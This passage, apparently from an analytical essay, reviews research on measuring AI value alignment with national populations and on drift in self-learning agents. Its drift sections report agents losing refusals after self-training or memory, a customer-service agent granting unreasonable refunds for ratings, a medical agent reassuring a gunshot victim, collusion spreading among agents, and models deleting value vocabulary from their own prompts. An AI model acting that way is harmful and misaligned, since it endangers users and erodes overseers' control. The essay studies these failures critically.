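The right score therefore depends on the assistant's task. Matching the most common answer (SVA) suits questions that need one answer for everyone and that the majority may decide, such as opening hours. N-SVA suits an assistant that should stay out of political disputes. The distance between distributions suits an assistant that has to describe what residents think, for example in a briefing for parliament. For this task, Johnson (2026) is right to argue in *Measuring the Machine* for capturing whole distributions rather than single verdicts. Matching a distribution would be a bad way to decide claims, because an office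 could end up accepting half of all late claims at random.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. If 40 of 100 people switch from "agree" to "neutral", the distance is 40 points, and it is still 40 if they switch to "disagree". Wasserstein distance measures how far answers move along the scale as well as how many move. With 1 as the maximum, it is 0.2 for the first change and 0.4 for the second, so it is better for questions with ordered answers.

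Even a suitable distance measure can make a model seem closer to a society's values than it is. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, gives each country six scores, including one for individualism. The models' answers stayed near the middle whichever country they were supposed to represent. India seemed to be the best match only because its own scores are near the average.

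Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's distance from the average by the models' distance from that country. A program that gave the average answer for every country would get a ratio of 1, provided both distances use the same scale. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries were below 1, including China at 0.87 and Bangladesh at 0.59, so the average answer would have been a better guess for those 15 than the models' answers. The ministry should likewise compare its assistant's score with what a trivial strategy would get.

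### Values taken from the news

Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*, replaced surveys with news. Their test, NaVAB, covers China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They built it in five steps:

1. A program sorted millions of articles into topics, and GPT-4 and human reviewers kept those that touched on values.
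2. GPT-4 extracted statements of value from the articles.
3. A program looked for statements that contradicted each other and removed those that departed from the dominant position in their source.
4. GPT-4 labelled each remaining statement as "quoted", if it came from a named person or organisation, or "official", if it expressed the outlet's own view.
5. GPT-4 turned each statement into a question and wrote a reversed version of the statement.

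This produced about 26,000 statements of each kind for China and between 1,500 and 2,800 for each of the other countries.

The models scored about the same on quoted and official statements. When GPT-4 had to choose between the original and the reversed statement, for example, it chose the original for 91.0 per cent of the American quoted statements and 90.5 per cent of the official ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the values individuals express largely agree with those of the official media in the same country.

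That conclusion doesn't follow, because two sets of statements can be equally easy for a model without agreeing with each other. The people quoted also aren't a representative sample of the public, because journalists chose them and removing contradictions then deleted many of the views that differed from the dominant one. If a newspaper backs the bank search and quotes both a minister and a tenants' union, the union's objection is the statement most likely to be deleted. The comparison can show at most that models handle an outlet's own statements and the statements it quotes similarly. A survey of the public would be needed to find out whether either set matches public opinion.

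"Official" also means different things in different countries. The Chinese sources include the foreign ministry and the *People's Daily*, while the American ones are CNN and the *New York Times*, which are private companies.

Some of the news is very old. The German articles come from a collection of 13 billion words from historical newspapers, according to Majstorovic's *Public Domain Newspapers (German)*. The newspapers come from a portal that covered 1671 to 1950 when it opened, according to Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *The German Digital Library starts the German Newspaper Portal* (2021). Most models scored lowest on Germany. Shi and colleagues suggest that the languages in the models' training data may explain differences between countries, but the German scores may be low simply because a modern model's answers differ from the views in old newspapers.

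The scores depend even more on the form of the question. When the models wrote free answers and another model judged which statement each answer was closer to, GPT-4's score on the American quoted statements fell from 91.0 to 50.1 per cent, and the other models' scores also fell by about half. Choosing between two statements at random would also score about 50 per cent, so the free answers provide hardly any evidence of agreement. Shi and colleagues nevertheless regard the two methods as consistent, because the pattern across countries is similar.

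The high multiple-choice scores may arise because an original statement often sounds more natural than its reversal. In one example from the instructions for GPT-4, Barack Obama suffered discrimination as a child in Indonesia but remained unmoved, and in the reversal he "has always lived in the shadow". A model could choose correctly here without sharing any American value. GPT-4 also scored between 84 and 93 per cent on the quoted statements of all five countries, which suggests that most of the questions are not about matters on which the countries differ.

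### Does it help to name the country?

If the assistant's answers don't match a society's values, the easiest remedy is to tell it which country it serves. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this on four large models in July 2026, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic and Jordan or Hindi and India.

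The researchers recorded each model's answer in English with no country named. They then tried four other prompts and measured how far each moved the answer towards survey responses from the matching country. When a prompt named no country, they used responses from all speakers of its language instead. They used the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest. The table shows the average improvement on a scale of 0 to 100, with a negative number where the model's answers moved away from the human answers.

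| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The local language, no country | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| The user is from the country | +0.7 | +1.8 | +3.8 | −0.7 |
| Answer as if from the country | +3.1 | +1.9 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Predict the answer of someone from the country | +7.3 | +1.9 | +7.5 | +3.4 |

Naming the country usually narrowed the gaps, but not by much. They started at 31 to 37 points, and even the best results closed only about a fifth of them. Many changes also went in the wrong direction or too far. When GPT-5.4 had to predict, its answers moved by 26 points on average, but the gap narrowed by only 7.

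Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because the models gave one answer per question, while survey respondents gave a range of answers. In the late-claims example, the best single answer leaves a Wasserstein distance of 0.35, or 35 points on this scale. The improvements are therefore more informative than the size of the gaps.

The gains were largest on religion and for countries whose values differ visibly from those of English-speaking countries. Three of the models improved most on Jordan. The models did much worse on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust in China. These results would worry a benefits office, since many of its decisions depend on how residents see public institutions. Predictions for Britain, the United States and French-speaking Canada improved little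 or not at all. Qwen's predictions for these three became worse, moving away from the human answers on about 40 per cent of the questions and closer on only a quarter.

As a control on KorNAT, Lee and colleagues asked models how someone from the United States would respond, as well as how someone from Korea would. The Korean prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's A-SVA from 0.435 to 0.503, and the American prompt raised it to 0.486, so three quarters of the gain came without any mention of Korea. The Korean prompt raised GPT-4's A-SVA by 0.08, while the American prompt raised it very little.

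Wedgwood and colleagues stress that predicting a population's answers is a different task from adapting to a user or playing a role. A model can correctly predict that most Jordanians call God very important and still give a Jordanian advice that ignores religion. The best row in the table therefore measures knowledge of a society. The assistant needs that knowledge, but having it doesn't make the assistant follow that society's values.

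### Do national models match national values?

A government might hope to avoid the problem by using a model built in its own country. In the most thorough test of this approach, *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models for Indian users with six global ones, most of them of similar size.

On a map of national values based on ten World Values Survey questions, the population of the United States was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was. The researchers also asked the models 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. With plain prompts in English, no model leaned significantly towards India, and three of the Indian models leaned towards the United States. Sarvam-M, the Indian model closest to India on the map, leaned further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the French model its developers had built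 it from. Asking in Hindi or telling the models to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 per cent of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17 per cent in the United States. Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad". That counts as a failure of alignment on this test, but an Indian ministry could hardly want its assistant to favour a form of government that would contradict the country's democratic constitution.

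Smaller comparisons had similar results. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais on Arabic, YandexGPT on Russian and Airavata on Hindi, and none predicted its own population's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. These three are much smaller than the leading models, so size may explain part of the difference. Sukiennik and colleagues found that even models from Chinese companies matched American values better than they matched Chinese values.

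National models have a better record on knowledge, though not a uniform one. HyperCLOVA X answered 76 per cent of KorNAT's Korean history questions correctly, compared with 53 per cent for PaLM-2 and 34 per cent for GPT-4. Agarwal and colleagues could compare four Indian models with the global models they were built on, and three were worse than the originals at questions about Indian customs. Training may explain the difference. Naver trained HyperCLOVA X on a large body of Korean text, while several Indian developers only fine-tuned an existing model. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian material, especially for the first stage of training. They also note that developers have judged regional models mainly on fluency, so these results do not rule out success for a country that trains directly on values.

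### From survey answers to decisions

Before relying on a survey score, the ministry would have to check that the score doesn't depend on incidental features of the test, such as which questions go unanswered. GPT-4 declined to answer 14 per cent of KorNAT's value questions, and Gemini gave no usable answer to 21 per cent of the prediction questions in the July study. Scores that leave these questions out measure agreement only on the subjects the model answered.

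The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. When Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, about family, small changes, such as replacing "important" with "unimportant", led to different answers. Her own test therefore averages the answers to several versions of each question.

Studies disagree about whether prompting a model in a country's language brings it closer to that country's opinions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that the prompt's language can significantly steer a model towards them, but in the July study the local language alone moved three of four models slightly away. The safest course is to test the assistant in every language that residents use.

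A model can also score well by reproducing a stereotype. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore what they valued and what they thought their community valued. When models played members of these communities, their answers varied less than those of the real people. The models' answers were also closer to what people thought their community valued than to what people valued themselves, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. An assistant that had learned these patterns would misjudge a pensioner who doesn't fit them, and comparing national averages would not reveal the mistake.

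The human answers go out of date too. The World Values Survey data in the July 2026 study date from 2017 to 2022, and KorNAT describes Korea in 2023. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that models match contemporary opinion better than earlier opinion. If a society has changed since the last survey, a model that reflects its present values may lose points.

An assistant's stated values may also differ from its actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose in concrete situations, and found poor agreement that varied with the culture and the topic. For example, an assistant could endorse extra help for people who cannot cope with forms, but still close a claim because the form had a blank page.

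People's own survey answers are also a poor guide to their choices in concrete situations, which is a more basic problem for survey tests. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the weakness may come from the language model that translated people's descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's categories. Participants also put conformity ahead of independence on questions of law and rights, but far behind it on choices about their own lives. An assistant could therefore match every survey answer and still predict poorly what residents would want done with a particular claim.

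User ratings can't fill this gap. Yao and colleagues analysed people's explanations for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

The ministry would learn more by testing the assistant on the work it does. It could write 200 realistic claims that the law leaves open, ask residents what the office should do in each case and which value matters most, and compare their answers with the assistant's decisions. Collecting 219 answers per claim, as in KorNAT, would take 2,190 residents judging 20 claims each, about a third as many people as took part in the Korean survey. Claims that the law settles need no survey, because officials can check the assistant's decisions against the statute.

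## Does learning on its own move a system away from its values?

Suppose the assistant passes such a test on its first day and then starts to learn from its cases. Its users are honest, and nobody tries to change its values. Experiments since 2025 have mostly found that systems in this position drift anyway. But nearly all of these experiments measure general safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than the values of one society. They also cover only drift by the system, because no society's values changed during the experiments.

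Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it in 2016, but some users had set out to corrupt it. Most of the recent experiments leave out such deliberate attempts and study how ordinary experience affects a system's values.

### Feedback that rewards something other than the target

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems and a small model, Qwen3-4B, to test the effect of misleading feedback. On each problem, the model lost 0.7 points if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it reasoned unaided. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The model rarely needs the tool on simple problems, so it usually scores half a point more without it. On hard problems, the model scores higher on average with the tool if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points,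 since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The researchers trained two copies of the model to use the tool properly, one with DPO and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded both correct answers and tool use. Each copy then solved simple problems over five rounds, with a record of its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. The weights stayed fixed during these rounds, so any change came from that record. The researchers then tested both copies on hard problems, and the table shows the results.

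| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained copies started out more accurate than the untrained model and ended up less accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that aggressive preference training can make the later collapse worse. That may be true, but accuracy fluctuated from round to round, and the DPO copy finished only 1.3 points behind the untrained model. It is safer to conclude that five rounds of easy problems erased the benefit of the training. The decline in tool use explains only part of the lost accuracy, because the untrained model's tool use fell by almost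 half while its accuracy fell by less than 5 points.

The feedback in this experiment was accurate. Unaided reasoning was the better choice on simple problems, but those problems were a poor guide to the hard ones. A public-service assistant could similarly learn not to look up the statute. If most claims are routine, answering without checking is faster and usually right, and after a month of routine claims the assistant might also stop checking difficult ones.

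Optimising an agent's workflow for performance can also cause drift. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps an agent follows, to improve an agent's score on a coding test. Over 20 rounds, AFlow expanded a single step of writing an answer into a procedure that produced three answers and combined them into one. On harmful coding requests, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

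The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution. In one case it chose a working program that contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed text. An official who read a description of this workflow would see nothing wrong with it. If the benefits office let its assistant draft three letters and send the most complete one, that letter might likewise reveal too much about a claimant's family.

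### Forgetting during self-training

Catastrophic forgetting can damage a model's safety behaviour as well as its knowledge, because both depend on the same weights. Shao and colleagues looked for this damage in models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. The problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, yet every model the researchers tested became less safe, including on harmful requests unrelated to coding.

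They also repeated the training on two models for 200 steps and tested safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. A ministry that regularly tested its assistant against the original version would have a fair chance of noticing this kind of drift before it went far.

The change was starker in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks like those it recently failed. Before self-training, the agent refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites. This is probably because its practice rewarded finishing tasks and never required it to refuse, so nothing in the training preserved its ability to refuse.

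An assistant that trained on its own successful letters would train on many about parking fines and very few for hospital patients who file late. It could get worse at the rare cases even if every example it trained on was good.

### Memories that favour whatever worked before

An agent can also drift while its weights stay the same. In the experiment with the largest effect, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spend three rounds solving real software problems and storing summaries of the strategies that worked. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4 per cent without these memories to 54.4 per cent with them, while the share it completed rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the memories, it neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter.

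In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models to investigate why harmless experience, such as notes on fixing software, can weaken refusals. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful ones. All seven became more likely to carry out the harmful tasks.

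Long prompts can make models less reliable regardless of content, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that five of the models carried out.

| Model | No memories | With memories of harmless tasks | Equally long prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
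| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The memories described how to complete tasks but hardly ever when to stop. Half of GPT-4o's cases on the web involved generic procedures, and another 45 per cent involved steps that were harmless where the agent had learned them but risky in the new setting. Agents behaved worse as they retrieved more memories for each task.

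In some cases, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to do. This explained between 18 and 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model. Some of the original safety therefore came from incompetence, and any improvement in skill would have removed it.

Memories can also make an agent refuse too much. When the researchers added harmful tasks to the agents' experience and stored the refusals, the agents stayed safer but completed fewer harmless tasks. This would also be drift in a benefits office, where an assistant that had just handled many fraudulent claims might start turning away honest people whose papers looked similar.

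#### A sudden change

Self-training reduced safety gradually, but memory can change an agent's behaviour between one test and the next. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent through 100 conversations and gave it the same ten test questions after every tenth one. Its answers stayed about equally safe until the test at round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten questions in one scenario are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the logs make it unusually clear that a single high rating caused the collapse.

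In a larger test, the same researchers wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, then gave each agent a new request. One medical agent had memories of patients who liked being reassured. When a user reported a gunshot wound, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, put past success ahead of the user's or the organisation's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers had designed the memories to mislead, so these figures measure how strongly a bad memory can influence a model, not how often agents form one.

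*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful shortcuts from memory and unsafe reuse of tools remain at "non-negligible levels" in tests of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Tools that outlast the situation they were made for

A tool written for one task may rest on assumptions that are unsafe in the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a small program, and the second was similar but contained a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and then use it on an archive built to reach protected files. Across eight models, the agents handled the later task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In a separate example, an agent built a tool for finding names and phone numbers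 in customer data and reused it on medical records. The tool left ages and postcodes in place, which could identify the patients.

The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the most careful of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time, but this mainly shows that models are bad at spotting hidden code. Neither tool experiment included an agent without a learning history, so an agent that wrote a new program for every task might have done just as badly.

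#### Comparing each agent with one that never learned

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between an agent that has learned and a copy that has not. The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, health records and bank details. In each of 48 sequences, it first does five tasks, during which it may change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch learning off and give the agent and the copy the same five safety tests.

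The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests (44 per cent), while their twins failed none. The twins' perfect score is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests. They used a program that repeatedly reworded tasks to find tests that the learning agent would fail and its twin would pass. The program's full record, which includes the tests it rejected, gives a fairer comparison. In that record, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the twins failed 833 (24 per cent).

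Both agents failed in 591 of these attempts, so more than half of the 1,105 failures also happened to an agent that had learned nothing. Without the twins, it would have been easy to blame learning for all of them. The difference of 8 percentage points is still far larger than chance would explain. However, a program had been steering these tasks towards failure, so the difference doesn't predict how often an ordinary assistant would go wrong. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, also acted as judge for all three.

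Learning made the agents more useful at the same time. In the selected sequences, they completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, while the twins completed 35.7 per cent. A ministry that tracked only completed claims would see an improvement and approve the changes.

Agents that had changed their tools failed most often, in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for agents that had changed their instructions and 37 per cent for those that had changed their memory. One agent had written a tool that blacked out private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. Agents also tended to lose the note of where a piece of information belonged when they stored it in memory. The benefits assistant could make the same mistake if it stored a claimant's diagnosis to handle her late claim and then mentioned it months later in a letter about her son's school place.

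### Imitation among agents

A national service would run many copies of its assistant, and the copies might learn from one another. Han and colleagues studied this with eight agents that each chose whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each of three rounds, each agent saw what the others had done and earned.

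When collusion was rewarded only if at least four agents took part, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. But if eight agents each collude independently with a probability of 35.7 per cent, at least four will collude in about three groups out of ten. The agents in these groups then see that collusion is rewarded. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

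Collusion generally spread when it needed only two or four colluders to succeed, but when it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing. Agents with the same training ended up with opposite habits depending on whether the first attempts succeeded. In the public service, one copy's trick of asking for one more document instead of deciding could spread if the other copies saw how few of its decisions were overturned, but the trick would die out if residents' complaints counted against it.

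In another experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number, some instructed to raise it and others to lower it. The DPO-trained agents rarely departed from their instructions over six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often. Han and colleagues don't establish why the training lasted here but not in the mathematics experiment. Heavily outnumbered agents were the most likely to give in, which matters for anyone who hopes to represent a society's minorities by giving each one an agent in a debate.

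Liu and colleagues tracked agents outside the laboratory, on a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, and concluded that taking part in the network may not make them less safe.

### Training on its own output

After some years, the assistant would have written many of the letters, summaries and guidance notes in the country's public records, and later versions would train on them. Early studies of this loop followed a single model that learned from its own text. Liu and Han (2026) review those studies in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* and report that rare kinds of text disappear first and quality declines afterwards, a process researchers call model collapse.

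Liu and Han had eight small models write a shared pool of text, then trained each model on that pool, starting from its original weights, and repeated this for five generations. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Words grew longer, and passages often trailed off into strings of loosely related terms, although the models did not start repeating themselves. Adding human text slowed this change but did not alter its direction. After five generations, models whose pool was half human text lagged about 1.7 generations behind the same mix of models trained without human text.

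The loss also depends on the human text that goes in. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. On one collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the added text came from models, and the damage grew until the share reached about half. Across 800 sets of texts, losses tended to be greater in those with a more varied vocabulary and smaller in those of higher quality. Texts that covered a wider range of meanings also kept their quality better. The losses in one kind of text depended almost entirely on the human examples of that kind, so good Wikipedia articles did little to prevent losses in the tweets.

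In an experiment that comes close to the subject of values, they trained models on tweets by American senators, in mixtures ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Strongly partisan mixtures produced milder text over the generations, but a moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up leaning left. Extreme tweets mostly gave way to neutral ones. The models had only 1 to 2 billion weights, and all the text was in English and about American politics, so the directions may not hold elsewhere. But the result shows that a model's political position can move without anyone choosing a new one. An assistant that trained on its own summaries of public debate might gradually come to describe the 60 to 40 split over late claims as a mild consensus.

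Filtering the generated text makes things worse if the filter is poor. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selecting text by its likeness to an incomplete set of real examples speeds up the loss of variety. If all the ministry's example letters concerned claims in the majority language, a filter based on them would keep discarding good letters to people who made claims in other languages.

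### Would a society's values drift in the same way?

These experiments measured refusals, tool use, privacy and collusion, and in one case American party politics. A brief search of the literature found no study that followed the values of a country or culture through successive rounds of self-learning. A few come near:

- *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles from the World Values Survey and let them hold discussions. The agents often failed to express their assigned values from the outset, and then changed comparatively little. They were talking, though, and not learning from results. The study is also a reminder that a system can be far from its target without drifting at all.
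- In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. In 22 of 54 runs, a model at least once removed the vocabulary of a core value. The values were general ones, and a value can outlast the words for it.
- *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested whether value statements influence the software that an agent develops. It inserted the statements again at every step, so it can't show whether they would have lasted on their own.
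- *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) traced shifts in cultural values with 237 survey questions, but during ordinary fine-tuning.

We can therefore only infer whether a society's values would weaken before or after general safety behaviour does, and there are reasons to expect either.

Local values might be lost sooner than refusals of dangerous requests because less training supports them. Developers put great effort into making models refuse such requests, whereas the charter step for the newer Apertus model was short. A small country also has less text for a model to learn from. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) cites evidence that naming a country works better when its language is well represented in a model's training data. A model that loses its local training would therefore probably return to the outlook of larger countries. Training on generated text would make this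 more likely. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that such text easily overwhelms small bodies of real writing and further marginalizes rare cultural forms.

Feedback also affects local values more often. People rarely ask a benefits office how to build a bomb, so an assistant there gets little feedback on its refusals. But almost every letter involves some judgement about fairness, privacy or help, and applicants react to all of these judgements. If their reactions have a steady bias, it will affect local values every day.

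The same exposure could instead make local values last longer. Residents notice when a letter uses the wrong form of address or ignores a local custom, and their complaints correct the assistant, while nobody in the office is likely to test whether it still refuses to write malicious software. Much of the drift in the experiments was also toward a greater readiness to act, which threatens refusals more directly than preferences about how to act. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training mostly left a model's stances unchanged when the examples differed only in style, so training on ratings for speed and tone might also leave them unchanged. But coding practice weakened refusals that had nothing to do with code, so training can weaken a value even when the two are unrelated.

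I suspect the answer differs from value to value, even among those on parliament's single page. Privacy looks vulnerable, because it requires the assistant to hold information back when sharing it would finish the job. The assistant may also become less plain with people about what the law allows them when they are entitled to nothing, since applicants tend to give bad ratings to bad news. Equal treatment could erode unnoticed, because residents see only their own letters and can't tell that a neighbour with the same facts got a different answer. Extra help for people who cannot cope with forms has the best prospects, because it fits an assistant's growing readiness to act and earns gratitude, though the assistant learns of that gratitude only if these people manage to fill in the feedback form.

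## What should the system do when the society's values change?

In a 1996 Gallup poll, the first to ask the question, 27 per cent of Americans said the law should recognise same-sex marriages. In 2023, 71 per cent did. Suppose an American benefits office had based its assistant's target on the 1996 answers, and the assistant had never drifted from that target. By 2023 it would have treated married same-sex couples in a way that most of the country rejected.

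Support rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year on average. If the office tolerated a gap of 5 points, it would have had to replace the target after about three years. Other norms change more abruptly. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote work, which once seemed unprofessional but which many industries now accept. A model that learned mostly from text written before the COVID pandemic could still advise against it. The paper also says that researchers have worked a great deal on updating models' factual knowledge, but much less on updating their norms.

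An outdated target can also affect the society itself. If residents rely on the assistant, its old values may influence them and make their own values change more slowly.

### How an assistant can slow a society down

Tomašev and colleagues modelled this effect in July 2026. They treat each set of values as a point in an abstract space. They add a third point, the environment (E), to the person's values (V) and the assistant's estimate of those values (M). E is the set of values that would serve the person best under current conditions.

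At each step, experience moves people a share w of the way from V to E. The assistant pulls them a share α of the way from V to M, and then corrects its estimate by moving M a share λ of the way to V. M therefore always reflects the person's past. The changes in one step are

ΔV = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

ΔM = λ(V − M)

The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures influence, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards one's neighbours. This pull is zero if everyone has the same values and lives under the same conditions. Leaving out exploration makes the equations easy to solve.

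Suppose the environment moves steadily at speed v. After a while, V and M move at that speed too, and the distances between the three points stop changing. M can move at speed v only if λ(V − M) = v, so the assistant lags behind the person by v/λ. V can move at speed v only if w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Putting the first result into the second gives

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same expression in continuous time. The table uses v = 0.001 and w = 0.05.

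| | People's distance from the environment, E − V | Assistant's distance from people, V − M |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.02 | – |
| Strong influence, slow learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Strong influence, fast learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Weak influence, slow learning (α = 0.05, λ = 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Nobody estimated these settings from real people, so the table shows how the quantities relate but not how large they are in any country.

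A survey that compares the assistant with residents measures only the last column. With slow learning, that distance is 0.01 whether the assistant influences people strongly or weakly, so the ministry could get an excellent result while the assistant held residents six times as far behind as they would be without it. Residents would also have little reason to complain. The model assumes people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but at a distance of 0.01 and the paper's default settings, they would still use it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse because it can hide how outdated the assistant's estimate is.

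With a frozen target, λ is zero and M never moves. By the same equations, people then move at only w/(α + w) of the environment's speed. With α = 0.5, that is one eleventh, so they fall further behind the environment for as long as it keeps moving.

The simulations included exploration and social ties again. A thousand people, each with an assistant, moved through a space of 60 dimensions, 40 for the whole society and 20 for local communities. The stronger the assistants' influence, the further people fell behind a gradually changing environment. After a sudden shift of 0.8 units, strongly influenced people also took longer to regain 90 per cent of their earlier wellbeing, which the model calculates from the distance to E. Recovery slowed most sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In another run, after the environment jumped by 1.5 units, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly,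 while one with α = 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using its assistants.

Institutions can slow down as well, because parliaments and courts respond to what people think. In one extension of the model, the environment moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The whole society then advances at

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, this is half of v without an assistant and one seventh of v with strong influence and slow learning. In the second case, E − V is only about 0.017, compared with 0.12 in the table, because the environment has slowed to the rate at which the people change. An official who watched only this gap would conclude that the society was keeping up well.

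Tomašev and colleagues also tried an adaptive assistant, whose influence falls when V is far from E and returns when the person has caught up. In their simulation, this let people move away from their old values after a shock. But if λ stays low, M remains near the old values and pulls people back once the influence returns, so a second version also raises λ when it lowers the influence. Both versions depend on the distance between V and E, which no one can measure directly. A benefits office might use a rise in successful appeals as a sign that conditions have changed, though appeals can rise for many other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that fast updates may make the system swing back and forth.

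### Is the society moving in the right direction?

In the model, E counts as the best set of values for current conditions, so every move towards it is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong. If a society is losing its respect for human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values may protect them, yet in the equations this would count only as a harmful delay. Suppose a fraud scandal raises support for searching every claimant's bank records from 65 to 80 per cent. The ministry could not use the model to determine whether residents have learned something about fraud or are panicking.

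A divided society may not have a single best set of values either. The model lets communities have different environments, and it can be extended to show how a national charter could affect them. In one example, two groups have best values of +1 and −1, and a charter fixed at 0 pulls on the assistants' estimates as strongly as the users do. With α = 0.5 and w = 0.05, the groups end up at about +0.17 and −0.17, even if their members never talk to one another. If +1 and −1 stood for opposite views on late claims, the assistant would have produced a compromise that neither side had negotiated.

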